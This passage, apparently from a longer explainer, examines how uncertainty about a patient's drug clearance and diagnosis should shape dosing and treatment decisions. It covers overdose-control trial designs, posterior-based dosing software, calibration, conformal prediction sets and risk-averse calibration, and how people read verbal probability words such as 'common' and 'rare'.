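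The risk of raising the dose after a severe reaction grows as the trial goes on, because each new result moves the posterior less. In the simulated 5-fluorouracil trial, a severe reaction in patient 10 would have led to a higher dose only if the bound had risen from 0.25 to 0.35. By patient 24, a bound of 0.30 was enough, and real trials have raised the bound in steps of 0.05. Strong priors have the same effect earlier in the trial. In 100 simulated trials with such priors, the bound needed at patient 10 averaged 0.30.

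Wheeler and colleagues' remedy is to raise the bound only after patients who have no severe reaction:

next bound = the smaller of 0.50 and α_min + (0.50 − α_min) × m / S

Here α_min is the starting bound, m is the number of patients after the first who had no severe reaction, and S is the number of such patients needed for the bound to reach 0.50. In a trial of 40 patients with θ = 1/3, they set S to 12⅔, so that the bound reaches 0.50 about halfway through on average. The bound starts at 0.10 and rises by about 0.03 with each patient who has no severe reaction. It doesn't rise after a severe reaction, so the next patient can't get a higher dose.

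They compared this remedy with other versions of the rule in ten scenarios, simulating 1,000 trials of 40 patients for each. One existing design keeps the bound at 0.25 up to patient 9 and then raises it by 0.05 for each of the next five patients, whatever happens. When any dose in the range was allowed, this design increased the dose after a severe reaction 5 to 21 times per 1,000 trials, depending on the scenario. The increases averaged 3.5 mg/m² and never exceeded 11 mg/m². With six fixed dose levels, such increases were rarer, but each was 50 mg/m². The flaw is therefore uncommon and usually small, and the remedy removes it while estimating the MTD about as accurately as the other rising-bound designs.

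Choosing between the rising bounds and a fixed bound of 0.25 is harder, because the fixed bound is safer for patients in the trial but may give later patients a dose based on a worse estimate. Trials with the fixed bound had the fewest severe reactions on average, but with six dose levels they also treated the fewest patients at the true MTD in eight of the ten scenarios. With the median as the final estimate, the typical error was around 40 mg/m² for the fixed bound, compared with 11.5 to 34.9 mg/m² for the rising bounds in nine of the ten scenarios.

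A recent trial of the experimental cancer drug DZ-002, described by Tighiouart and Rogatko, starts with a bound of 0.10 and adds 0.05 at each new dose, up to 0.50, regardless of patients' reactions, so Wheeler's warning applies. The trial also counts moderate side effects, which slow the escalation. The doses run from 0.8 to 15 mg/kg. After a first patient with at most mild side effects, the rule gave a dose far above 1.6 mg/kg, but the US Food and Drug Administration had limited each increase to a doubling, so the second patient's dose was 1.6 mg/kg. The agency evidently would not rely on the model's posterior alone after one patient. In 2,000 simulated trials of 20 patients, the design was generally safe, but when the true MTD was 4.53 mg/kg, near the bottom of the range, about 23% of trials had severe reactions in more than 43% of patients.

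Few trials have used overdose control. Wheeler and colleagues cite a review in which three of 1,235 phase I cancer trials published between 1991 and 2006 used it, and a later count of 17 trials that used it between 2001 and 2013.

### A cap for patient B

The same rule can limit patient B's chance of a concentration above 20 mg/L. Because concentration is infusion rate divided by clearance, B reaches a 5% cap when the rate divided by 20 equals the 5th percentile of B's clearance:

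5 × exp(−1.645 × 0.4) = 2.59 L/h, so the rate is 20 × 2.59 = 52 mg/h

The capped rate is 20 times the 5% quantile of clearance, so a network trained to predict that quantile would be enough to set it. The cap lowers B's rate from 75 to 52 mg/h and the chance of overdose from 24% to 5%, but it raises the chance of staying below 10 mg/L from 16% to 46%.

| Cap on the chance of exceeding 20 mg/L | Patient B's rate | Chance below 10 mg/L | Chance of 10 to 20 mg/L |
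|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76 mg/h | 14% | 61% |
| 10% | 60 mg/h | 33% | 57% |
| 5% | 52 mg/h | 46% | 49% |
| 1% | 39 mg/h | 72% | 27% |

The 25% limit on the probability of overdose that is common in cancer trials would have almost no effect on patient B's dose. For patient A, whose clearance is better known, the 5% limit permits 85 mg/h, which is more than the 75 mg/h chosen to reach the middle of the therapeutic window. Investigators in a cancer trial would give the highest permitted dose, on the assumption that more drug works better. There is no reason to do this when the drug has a therapeutic window, so the limit should only set the maximum dose.

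A doctor worried about undertreatment could instead cap the chance of a concentration below 10 mg/L at 5%. For patient B, this requires 97 mg/h, which gives a 46% chance of exceeding 20 mg/L. Any rate from 59 to 85 mg/h keeps both risks at or below 5% for patient A, but no rate does so for patient B. With this window, meeting both limits requires the spread of the logarithm of clearance to be at most 0.21, about half of B's. Until a measured concentration narrows B's distribution, the doctor has to decide which error is worse.

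With antibiotics, undertreatment can be the greater danger, because a serious infection may kill before anyone corrects the dose. How much a lower dose matters depends on how steeply the chance of cure rises with exposure. *Uncertainty undermines the validity of antimicrobial pharmacodynamics* (Woodward, 2026) presents a simulated curve for vancomycin, made to resemble published data, in which the chance of success rises from 20% to 70% as exposure increases. Exposure is measured as the area under the concentration curve over 24 hours divided by the lowest concentration that stops the bacteria growing in the laboratory. On the simulated curve, halving this ratio from 400 hours to 200 lowers the chance of success from 38% to 28%.

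If patient B's drug followed this curve, with a ratio of about 400 at 75 mg/h, lowering the rate to 52 mg/h would reduce the chance of success by about 6 percentage points and the chance of overdose by about 19. The 5% cap would be worthwhile unless a failed treatment were more than about three times as bad as an overdose. A failed treatment may well be that much worse if the infection is life-threatening and the likely harm from an overdose is reversible kidney damage. Woodward's curve for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin runs from 5% to 85%, so the loss from too low a dose could be even larger.

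Low doses can also deprive patients of benefit in phase I cancer trials. Tighiouart and Rogatko cite an analysis of 465 trial protocols in which 18% of patients in the most recent decade responded to treatment, while fewer than 1% died from it. A cap that ignores the benefit of treatment is hard to justify to patients with no other options.

### Dosing software and the rest of the posterior

Model-informed precision dosing is the use of hospital dosing software for individual patients. Woodward reports that these tools widely use the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the single most probable set of parameters, and generally do not report the full posterior, though their makers often describe them as Bayesian.

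Discarding the rest of the posterior changes the dose even if the doctor considers overdosing and underdosing equally bad. Suppose a program minimises the squared difference between the concentration and the 15 mg/L target. If it assumes a clearance of exactly 5 L/h, it recommends 75 mg/h for both patients. If it averages the squared difference over each patient's whole distribution, the best rate is

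75 × exp(−1.5 × s²)

where s is the spread of the logarithm of clearance. This gives 74 mg/h for A and 59 for B. B's rate falls because the same misjudgement of clearance causes a larger error in concentration at a higher dose. At 59 mg/h, B's chance of exceeding 20 mg/L is 9%, not 24%, without any cap or extra penalty for overdosing.

The MAP estimate also depends on whether it is computed for clearance or for its logarithm. The most probable value of the logarithm of B's clearance corresponds to 5 L/h, but the most probable value of clearance itself is 4.3 L/h, because the distribution is skewed. Two programs with the same posterior could therefore recommend different doses, 75 and 64 mg/h, if they use different scales.

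*Simulating clinical trials for model-informed precision dosing* (Augustin, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of dosing the blood thinner warfarin in 1,000 virtual patients over 19 days. Doctors monitor warfarin by the INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots. The target INR was 2.5. A neural network chose a fixed daily dose from age and genotype alone. A deep reinforcement-learning program also used each day's INR. A pharmacological model used all the patient's measurements so far, but chose the dose from the MAP estimate. The virtual patients came from a detailed model of blood clotting, with random variation in vitamin K intake, dose timing and measurements.

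| | Neural network | Reinforcement learning | Pharmacological model with MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the target range on the last day | 47.0% | 65.8% | 75.1% |
| Median share of time in range | 45% | 68% | 74% |
| Above the range at some point | 67.1% | 65.1% | 95.9% |
| Highest INR in any patient | 7.99 | 29.03 | 4.91 |

The pharmacological model kept patients in range longest and avoided extreme values, but it overshot in almost everyone. The article describes the doses of three patients in detail, and the model started all three on 30 mg, then reduced the dose over the following days. The model may have had an advantage because the simulator took some elements from the same published warfarin model that this method used.

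Augustin and colleagues attribute the early overshoot to the MAP estimate. The software had sampled each patient's posterior but kept only its peak, which underestimated the response to warfarin when few measurements were available. This error shrank as the posterior narrowed, but final INRs still tended to be above the target, which they attribute to simplifications in the pharmacological model. Using the full posterior would not have corrected this second error. They recommend predicting the response with every plausible set of parameters, but no trial arm did this, so their explanation of the early overshoot remains untested.

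Maier, Hartung and colleagues developed a method of this kind for chemotherapy in 2020. Woodward describes it as carrying the full posterior forward for each new patient, so that the dose can reflect the uncertainty about that patient. According to Augustin and colleagues, a 2021 follow-up compared pharmacological models, reinforcement learning and a combination of the two in simulations of paclitaxel treatment.

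Paclitaxel can cause neutropenia, a shortage of the white blood cells called neutrophils, which leaves patients open to infection. Suppose a model's best guess for a patient's lowest neutrophil count is 0.8 billion cells per litre. Oncologists grade that count as severe, and anything below 0.5 as life-threatening. If the model's prediction for the natural logarithm of the count has a standard deviation of 0.4, the chance of falling below 0.5 is 12%. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it is practically zero. As with patients A and B, the best guess alone does not distinguish these two cases.

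Even the full posterior for a patient's clearance leaves out other sources of error. Laboratories usually find the lowest concentration that stops bacteria growing by testing concentrations that double at each step, so a result of 2 mg/L means the true value is between about 1 and 2. Dividing a patient's 24-hour exposure of 200 mg·h/L by 2 mg/L gives a ratio of 100 hours, but Woodward calculates a 95% range of 98.5 to 203. In this case, the standard calculation probably understates the drug's effect.

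The target ratio is uncertain too. Researchers often derive it by finding the exposure that best separates patients who recovered from those who did not. Woodward did this with 200 simulated patients and obtained a threshold of 296 hours, but repeated resampling of the same data also gave values such as 268, 407 and 531. (The caption of the article's figure gives 627 hours, apparently from another run.)

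He then simulated two patients on ciprofloxacin, each with two measured concentrations, and calculated the dose each would need. With the target fixed at 100 hours, the plausible doses spanned about a factor of two. When the target was also uncertain, they spanned several doublings. These are single simulations, and an agreed target based on several studies may be more reliable than the one he used. They still show that even with a precise estimate of a patient's clearance, the dose may remain very uncertain if the target is uncertain.

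Randomised trials can test whether such software helps patients. In 2022, Ewoldt and colleagues published a multicentre trial of model-informed dosing of beta-lactam antibiotics and ciprofloxacin in critically ill patients. According to Woodward, it provided evidence against a meaningful benefit, both in patients' outcomes and in how often they reached the target exposure. He suggests that unreliable inputs may explain the result, while Ewoldt and colleagues emphasised mechanistic reasons. The trial tested model-informed dosing as a whole, so it cannot show whether using the full posterior would have helped. To find out, researchers would have to randomise patients between two versions of the same software, one using the MAP estimate and the other the full posterior, with the same target and the same penalties for each kind of error.

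## Which form of uncertainty each kind of decision needs

The decision determines how much of the posterior over a patient's clearance is needed. A doctor who caps the chance of overdose needs just one quantile, but dosing software that keeps only the most probable clearance discards information that would change the dose. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) match each kind of decision-maker with a form of uncertainty that is sufficient, meaning that the decision-maker could discard everything else known about the patient and still choose just as well.

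The notes cover a single decision. The patient has a hidden state, such as drug clearance or a diagnosis. The doctor sees an observation, such as the patient's record, and chooses an action, whose utility depends on the state.

| What the decision-maker has and wants | Sufficient form of uncertainty | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities; best average utility | Posterior for the patient's state | Highest average utility |
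| True probabilities; best utility reached with, say, 95% probability | Prediction set | Best worst case in the set |
| A fixed network; best average utility | Calibrated probabilities | Act as if the network were right |
| Limited data, no assumed model | Set of plausible distributions | Best worst-case average over the set |
| Limited data, an assumed family of models | Posterior for the model's parameters | Highest utility averaged over the models |

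### Choosing by the average

A risk-neutral doctor calculates, for each action a,

U(a) = sum over states s of p(s | record) × u(s, a)

and picks the action with the highest value. The record affects the result only through the posterior p(s | record), so the posterior is sufficient whatever the utilities are. A doctor who has already settled the utilities may need less. Under the nine-to-one loss, for example, the 10th percentile of the ideal infusion rate determines the dose. A network that serves doctors with different views of harm has to supply the whole distribution.

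Kiyani and colleagues use a table of utilities for chest X-rays:

| Action | If normal | If COVID-19 | If pneumonia | If lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| More testing | 4 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |

Suppose a patient's X-ray is 90% likely to be normal and 10% likely to show COVID-19. Taking no action has an average utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0. More testing has an average utility of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.4, and the other two actions average less than 3. A risk-neutral doctor therefore takes no action.

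Doctors rarely know the true probabilities. They usually have the output of a network that somebody else trained, and they can act on it as if it were correct when the network is calibrated. Among all patients to whom a calibrated network assigns a 90% probability of being normal and a 10% probability of COVID-19, exactly 10% have COVID-19. For that group, the action with the highest average utility under the network's probabilities therefore also has the highest actual average utility. No other rule that relies only on the network's output does better, and the doctor can predict the average utility in advance.

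A perfectly calibrated network can still be uninformative. Simeone gives the example of one that ignores the observation and predicts the population's frequencies for everyone. Suppose half of all patients are like patient A and half are like patient B, and a network predicts the same mixture of the two distributions for everyone. It correctly predicts that 12% of patients would exceed 20 mg/L at 75 mg/h. Under the nine-to-one loss, the best single rate for that mixture is 54 mg/h, which is too low for A, whose best rate is 66 mg/h, and too high for B, whose best rate is 45 mg/h.

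Full calibration is also hard to check. With four possible findings, a hospital would need many patients for every combination of four probabilities. Simeone notes that the most common measure, the expected calibration error, therefore uses only the probability of the most likely class. For the patient above, it would test the 90% for a normal X-ray but not how the network divided the other 10%.

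Zhao, Kim and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement, decision calibration, in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021). Under it, each decision rule in a chosen collection must have the same average utility whether that is calculated from the predictions or from the true outcomes. This can be pictured as sorting patients by the action a rule recommends and comparing predicted with observed frequencies in each group. If the rule recommends no action for 1,000 patients, and their predicted probabilities of COVID-19 average 5%, then 50 of them should have it. The network may have predicted 2% for half of them and 8% for the rest when the true figure was 5% for all, but this error is harmless as long as all 1,000 get the same action. The average utility of every alternative is also correct for the group, so the doctor could not gain by switching all of them to more testing, for example.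 The guarantee covers only the rules in the collection, so a hospital that changed the utility it assigns to a missed case might have to check again.

### When the data are too few to fix the probabilities

Suppose a hospital has no network, only records of 100 similar patients. Clearance was above 7.5 L/h in 15 of them, between 3.75 and 7.5 in 81, and below 3.75 in 4. At 75 mg/h, the first group would get too little drug (a score of 0 on the earlier scale), the second the right amount (1) and the third too much (−5). The average score is 0.81 − 5 × 0.04 = 0.61, better than the 0 for giving no drug. But Simeone shows that the true average falls short of such an estimate about half the time, which he calls out-of-sample disappointment.

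One remedy is to replace the observed frequencies with a set of distributions close to them, also called a credal set, and apply the max-min rule to the averages. The distance between two distributions can be the total variation, the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. For K classes and n patients, the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ if its radius is

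r = √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

With three classes, 100 patients and δ = 5%, r is 0.16. In the worst case, 16 percentage points move from the right concentration to an overdose, and the average drops from 0.61 to −0.35, so the rule selects no drug. With 1,000 patients in the same proportions, r is 0.05 and the worst-case average is 0.31, so the rule selects treatment. In both cases, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true average is no lower than the worst-case average.

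The formula is very conservative because it holds for any distribution. After 4 overdoses in 100 cases, its upper limit on the overdose risk is 20%, compared with about 10% for a standard 95% confidence interval. Simeone cites a proof that another measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives the least conservative guarantee of this kind in large samples.

Bayesian averaging is less conservative than the max-min rule but assumes more, because it requires a family of models and a prior for their parameters, such as a network's weights. Suppose five networks approximate the posterior and give a patient COVID-19 probabilities of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 70%, with a normal X-ray the only alternative. At their average of 18%, no action has an expected score of 8.2 and more testing 4.7, so Bayesian averaging favors no action. The max-min rule picks the action with the highest worst-case expected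 score across the same five distributions. It picks testing, which scores at least 4.1, because no action would score only 3.0 if the 70% estimate is right. That estimate alone sets the worst case for no action, but it gets only a fifth of the weight in the Bayesian average. If the family of models or the prior is wrong, the Bayesian average loses its justification, while the max-min rule's worst-case guarantee still holds as long as one of the five distributions is correct.

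The max-min rule over distributions can also favour choosing an action at random. In this example, testing a random 71% of such patients and leaving the others alone raises the guaranteed average from 4.1 to 5.7. Simeone points out that this is inconsistent, since identical patients would get different care.

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, uses no probabilities. The doctor sets a minimum acceptable result and picks the action that can tolerate the largest error in the estimate and still achieve it. Suppose the concentration must stay between 10 and 20 mg/L, and the estimated clearance is 5 L/h. At an infusion rate of 75 mg/h, the true clearance can be 25% below the estimate before the patient exceeds 20 mg/L. At 67 mg/h, the true clearance can differ from the estimate by 33% in either direction, and no other rate tolerates a larger error. The answer is the same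 for patients A and B, because the method uses only the estimate. It suits cases where nobody can judge how likely a large error is, but it wastes information when a network can provide that probability.

### Prediction sets and the max-min rule

A doctor who maximises value at risk wants the highest utility she can count on with, say, 95% probability. For her, a prediction set is enough. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe in its most common form:

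1. Set aside n patients whose diagnoses are known and whom the network did not see in training.
2. Give each a score for how poorly the network's output fits the true diagnosis, such as 1 minus the probability it gave that diagnosis.
3. Sort the scores and take as the threshold the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

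With 99 patients and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.92, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 8%. For the patient with a 10% chance of COVID-19, the set is {normal, COVID-19}.

The method works because a new patient from the same population is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, and so has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. This guarantee doesn't depend on the network's quality, though a poor network produces large sets. The argument fails if the new patient comes from a different population.

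Coverage of 95% is an average over patients, so it may be much lower for some kinds of patients and higher for others. Hullman and colleagues report that applied researchers sometimes mistake it for a statement about the individual. They also object that a prediction set does not show which of its members is more likely. A patient with a 40% chance of COVID-19 gets the same set, {normal, COVID-19}, as one with a 10% chance, so a risk-neutral doctor would lose the probabilities, which are the information she needs most.

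The max-min rule selects the action with the highest worst-case utility over the set, so it needs no ranking of the diagnoses. The worst utility over {normal, COVID-19} is 0 for no action, 2 for antibiotics, 2 for quarantine and 4 for more testing, so the rule selects testing. Kiyani and colleagues prove that for any α below 50%, this rule is the best in the worst case for a doctor who knows only the set and its coverage. Such a doctor can't rule out a population in which the true diagnosis is always the one in the set that is worst for the chosen action.

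A set still seems a crude summary, and one might expect a doctor with the full probabilities to reach a higher value at risk. Kiyani and colleagues' main theorem is that she can't, provided the set is well designed. They state the doctor's problem as choosing an action and a guaranteed utility ν for every patient, so that the average ν is as high as possible and the actual utility reaches ν for at least 1 − α of patients. The proof turns any solution into a prediction set and back:

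1. Take a policy that gives a patient action a with guarantee ν. Let the set be all outcomes for which a has a utility of at least ν. The true outcome is in this set exactly when the utility reaches ν, so the sets have coverage of at least 1 − α.
2. Within the set, the worst utility of a is at least ν. The max-min action is at least as good in the worst case, so nothing is lost.
3. Conversely, take any sets with coverage of at least 1 − α, and let the guarantee be the worst-case utility of the max-min action. Whenever the set contains the true outcome, the utility reaches the guarantee.

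The best policy and the best sets therefore achieve the same average guarantee. (If no outcome reaches ν for some patient, the proof puts the most favourable outcome in the empty set.)

The theorem applies only to the best sets with 95% coverage, and in dosing the choice of set noticeably changes the dose. If the set is a range of ideal infusion rates from l to h, the max-min dose under the nine-to-one loss is (9l + h) / 10, which makes the loss from overdosing at l equal to the loss from underdosing at h. Patient B's central 95% range is 34 to 164 mg/h, so the dose is 47 mg/h and the loss is at most 117. The worst-case loss is proportional to the length of the range, so the best set is the shortest range that contains 95% of the probability. That range is 28 to 148 mg/h. It gives a dose of 40 mg/h, which has the best value at risk, and a loss of at most 109.

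For the X-rays, the best sets can be surprisingly large. When the policy is more testing with a guarantee of 4, the corresponding set contains all four findings, because testing scores at least 4 for each of them. Adding a finding carries no penalty if it doesn't lower the guarantee. Such a set is useful for choosing the action, but it describes poorly what the patient probably has.

### Risk-Averse Calibration

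Building the best sets requires the true probabilities. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, instead uses a network's probabilities and corrects them with data from held-out patients.

1. For each patient and each level of coverage t, find the highest utility that some action reaches with probability at least t, according to the network. Call it θ(t).
2. Choose the coverage that maximises θ(t) + βt. The number β is the value of extra coverage, and it is the same for all patients.
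3. Let the patient's set be all outcomes for which the chosen action reaches that utility.
4. For the new patient, try each possible outcome in turn, as if it were the true one, and find the smallest β at which at least 1 − α of all the sets, the new patient's included, contain their outcomes. Keep the outcome if the new patient's set at that β contains it.
5. Apply the max-min rule to the outcomes kept, and report the worst-case utility as the guarantee.

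The last set contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α even if the network's probabilities are wrong. Better probabilities lead to higher guarantees.

A small example shows how β allocates the risk. Suppose half of all patients have a 10% chance of COVID-19, the other half have a 40% chance, and all other X-rays are normal. Doing nothing guarantees a utility of 10 if the prediction set is {normal}, while testing guarantees 4 if the set also includes COVID-19. Including COVID-19 therefore lowers the guaranteed utility by 6 for every patient, but it adds 40 percentage points of coverage for the higher-risk patients and only 10 for the others. With α = 5%, the best policy is to test the patients with a 40% chance and do nothing for those with a 10% chance. Coverage is then 100% in the first group and 90% in the second, which averages exactly 95%.

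Kiyani and colleagues tested Risk-Averse Calibration on a public database of chest X-rays. They trained an image-recognition network on 70% of the images, calibrated on 10% and tested on 20%. They compared it with a risk-neutral policy, which adjusted the same network with a strengthened form of decision calibration and took the action with the highest average utility. The risk-neutral policy took no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. Risk-Averse Calibration at a 2% risk level reduced this to below 10%, while average utility fell by less than 5%. It also gave higher guarantees at every risk level than the max-min rule with three existing kinds of conformal set. In a second test, on film recommendations, it cut recommendations of films that users rated 1 or 2 by 75% at a 5% risk level, while average utility fell by 15%.

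The X-ray result depends on the utility table, which Kiyani and colleagues produced with ChatGPT as a proof of concept. Under this table, taking no action is the best choice whenever the chance of COVID-19 is below 43% and the only other possibility is a normal X-ray. If taking no action in 60% of COVID-19 cases is a critical mistake, as the experiment's measure of error assumes, the table is largely to blame. It gives a missed case a score of 0, only 2 points worse than giving a healthy person antibiotics. If a missed case is a catastrophe, its score should be far lower. At a 10% chance of COVID-19, a risk-neutral doctor would order tests if a missed case scored below −46. With a score of −100, she would order them for any chance above about 5%.

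One advantage of the max-min rule is that once COVID-19 is in the set, the rule chooses testing whether a missed case scores 0 or −1,000, so nobody needs to agree on the number. But severity also has no effect on the choice when COVID-19 is outside the set. If a patient has a 3% chance of COVID-19, the set is {normal} and a missed case scores −1,000, the max-min rule takes no action. The risk-neutral doctor orders tests, because taking no action averages about −20. Value at risk has the same defect, and Simeone proposes CVaR where severity matters.

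### A guarantee for each action

In the example with two kinds of patients, the policy met its 95% target even though one in ten of the patients it did not test had COVID-19. The guarantee never failed for the tested patients, which raised the average enough to meet the target. An average guarantee can hide a dangerous action in this way whenever a safe action is common enough. A surgeon wants to know how often surgery goes badly for the patients selected for it, which can't be determined from the success rate of the hospital's whole policy.

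Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, therefore require the guarantee to hold separately for each action a:

P(utility ≥ ν | the policy chooses a) ≥ 1 − α

This requirement is circular because the prediction sets determine which patients get no action, and the sets must also achieve coverage among those patients. Zhu and colleagues replace the single β with a separate value for each action. They fit all the values together on the held-out patients, using the same lopsided penalty that trains a network to predict a quantile, and prove that the resulting sets have the required coverage for every action. In the example, the policy could no longer choose no action for the patients at 10%, and it would test everyone.

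The best action-conditional sets always yield a policy that satisfies the requirement but, unlike in the earlier theorem, some other policy may satisfy it with a higher average guarantee. Zhu and colleagues describe a specialised treatment that works very well for a few easily recognised patients and badly for others. A policy that doesn't use prediction sets could give the treatment only to those few, while one based on sets may have to fall back on a safe default because of borderline patients.

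They repeated the X-ray experiment with the same table at a 5% risk level. The rate of critical errors dropped from 3.99% with Risk-Averse Calibration to 0.35%, and the average set grew only from 3.25 to 3.37 of the four findings. The actions changed much more:

| Share of test patients | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | 44.5% | 1.8% | 0% | 53.7% |
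| Risk-Averse Calibration | 30.9% | 0.7% | 0% | 68.4% |
| Action-conditional method | 4.9% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 91.3% |

The table shows that the method sends nine patients in ten for more tests, which suggests that it is excessively cautious, although Zhu and colleagues take the small growth in set size as evidence that it is not. Testing everyone would produce no critical errors, because testing is never the worst action for any finding. A hospital with few scanners or laboratory staff might reasonably prefer the older method, or a table that penalizes tests more heavily.

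The risk-neutral policy never chose quarantine, which does better than testing on average only if COVID-19 is more than 50% likely. This suggests that the network was seldom confident that an X-ray showed COVID-19. A better network would probably leave less for any cautious rule to correct.

In a stress test on one rare action, the action-conditional sets contained the true finding about 93% of the time, which is better than the 87% for Risk-Averse Calibration but below the 95% target. The guarantee also remains an average over everyone who gets the same action. If the two-patient example included an equally large third group with certainly normal X-rays, the policy could again take no action for the patients with a 10% chance of an abnormal finding, because coverage among everyone receiving no action would be 95%.

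### From four actions to a continuous dose

The theory of the action-conditional method covers only a finite list of actions, but an infusion rate can take any value. Hardly any two patients get exactly the same rate, so there is no group in which to measure coverage. Zhu and colleagues suggest restricting the doses to a grid, such as 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 mg/h, on which the guarantee holds unchanged. They also suggest letting the value of coverage vary smoothly with the dose, but that would need a new proof.

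A fine grid has a cost. Under mild conditions, the coverage for action a is at least 1 − α and at most

1 − α + K / [(n + 1) × P(a)]

where K is the number of actions, n the number of held-out patients and P(a) the share of patients who get a. The last term limits how far the sets can overshoot their target. If patients are spread evenly over K doses, it equals K² / (n + 1). With 2,000 patients, this is 1.2 percentage points for five doses, 5 points for ten and 20 points for twenty. At a 95% target, any figure of 5 points or more is no limit at all, and the sets may be so large that the doses become needlessly cautious. The piperacillin study in Ghent had 282 patients in total, and even if all of them were available for calibration, five doses would give 8.8 points.

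A hospital could calibrate on a few broad bands, such as low, medium and high rates, and use another rule to choose the exact rate within a band. The guarantee would then cover each band as a whole, so a band could meet it even if it included a risky rate among safer ones.

Both algorithms also treat the outcome as unaffected by the action. This is true of a diagnosis, and of clearance if it stays the same at every dose. But the dose can affect whether the patient recovers, and the records show only what happened at the dose the patient received.

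## Uncertainty stated in words

Quantiles, prediction sets and posteriors are numerical, but doctors often describe uncertainty in words. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which only about 35% of obstetricians and gynaecologists said they routinely used numbers to discuss screening tests. In another, family doctors gave numbers or charts in 27% of visits that dealt with heart risk. Language models also tend to express doubt in sentences. A doctor can use such a sentence to choose a dose only if she can tell from it whether the dose meets her rule.

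### What a dosing rule needs

Suppose the rule is the 5% cap on patient B's chance of a concentration above 20 mg/L. To apply it, the doctor needs to know four things:

- **The event:** a concentration above 20 mg/L at a particular infusion rate.
- **The probability:** a single figure or a range.
- **The time span:** for example, from when the concentration settles until the first change of dose.
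- **The reference group:** the kind of patients among whom that share would have the event.

The statement "a high level is possible" gives none of these. At 75 mg/h, it is true of both patient A, whose chance of exceeding 20 mg/L is 0.2%, and patient B, whose chance is 24%.

"An overdose is unlikely" can lead two doctors to different decisions even when they apply the same rule to the same patient. Suppose readers take "unlikely" to mean anything from 2% to 30%. Patient B has a 2% chance of overdose at 44 mg/h and a 30% chance at 81 mg/h, and the cap allows up to 52 mg/h. A doctor who reads the sentence as 2% would give the dose, while one who reads it as 30% would refuse.

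How likely people think an outcome is when they read a probability word also depends on how bad the outcome is. Andreadis and colleagues found that people put the chance of a "common" side effect at 50% on average if it was mild and 43% if it was severe. They also cite research in which speakers' choice of word depended on their opinions and on how polite they were being. A doctor who weighs harm separately, through a utility, needs a probability that doesn't already include someone else's view of the harm.

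### How people read probability words

Andreadis and colleagues reviewed 33 studies published between 1967 and 2020. In 24 of them, people without medical training put a number on words such as "rare" or "likely". The table compares their pooled averages with the meanings the European Commission assigned to four of the words in 1998 for use in medicine leaflets.

| Word | European definition | Average reading | Range of individual answers |
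|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 60% | 5 to 100% |
| Common | 1 to 10% | 59% | 10 to 100% |
| Uncommon | 0.1 to 1% | 18% | 0 to 90% |
| Rare | 0.01 to 0.1% | 10% | 0 to 80% |
| Unlikely | none | 18% | 0 to 85% |
| Possible | none | 43% | not reported |

The range of 2% to 30% for "unlikely" was therefore a cautious assumption. In every study pooled, readers took "unlikely" to mean at least 13% on average, so a typical reader applying a 5% cap would reject any dose described that way, even if the writer meant 2%.

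*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) lists climate policy, law and intelligence forecasting among the fields that express uncertainty in words. Andreadis and colleagues report that research outside medicine also found wide variation in how people interpret these words. They pooled only health studies because people may judge risks to their health differently from other risks.

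The European labels were meant to solve the problem by giving each word a fixed meaning. *People's Understanding of Verbal Risk Descriptors in Patient Information Leaflets* (Webster, Weinman and Rubin, 2017) tested them on 1,003 adults in England, chosen to match the population aged 18 to 65 by age, sex, region and employment. Participants read, for example, that nausea was a common side effect of a drug, and estimated how many of 10,000 people taking it would be affected. For mild side effects, 81% thought "common" meant more than one in ten, the top of its official range.

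Participants in effect sorted all the words into two groups, likely and not likely. They gave almost the same answers for "common", "likely" and "high chance", and adding "very" made little difference, so a better choice of words is unlikely to help. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) mentions a study in general practice in which participants took even "almost never" to mean 9.9% on average, about twice the cap. Training might be more realistic for doctors than for patients, but Webster and colleagues cite studies in which physicians and pharmacists also overestimated the risks the labels describe.

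Even a doctor who knew the official meanings couldn't use them to apply a 5% cap. For patient B, "common" covers every infusion rate from 39 mg/h, with a 1% chance of overdose, to 60 mg/h, with a 10% chance, so it includes rates on both sides of the cap.

People also use the words differently when they choose them themselves. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, participants picked one of the five European labels for each of several frequencies. For a risk of 1 in 200, or 0.5%, 45% chose "common" and only 29% chose the official label, "uncommon". They may have chosen stronger words because they had only five labels for frequencies from 1 in 5 to 1 in 20,000. Still, the average reader takes "common" to mean a risk of 59%.

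### Whether numbers repair the misreading

Büchter and colleagues combined ten randomised trials that compared words with numbers in written information about side effects. People who read "common" estimated the risk about 35 percentage points higher than people who read the equivalent number, and the difference for "rare" was about 10 points. For common side effects, people who read numbers also said they were more likely to take the medicine, by 0.9 points on a six-point scale. Overestimating a side effect could therefore lead a patient to refuse a useful drug, though most of the choices in these trials were hypothetical.

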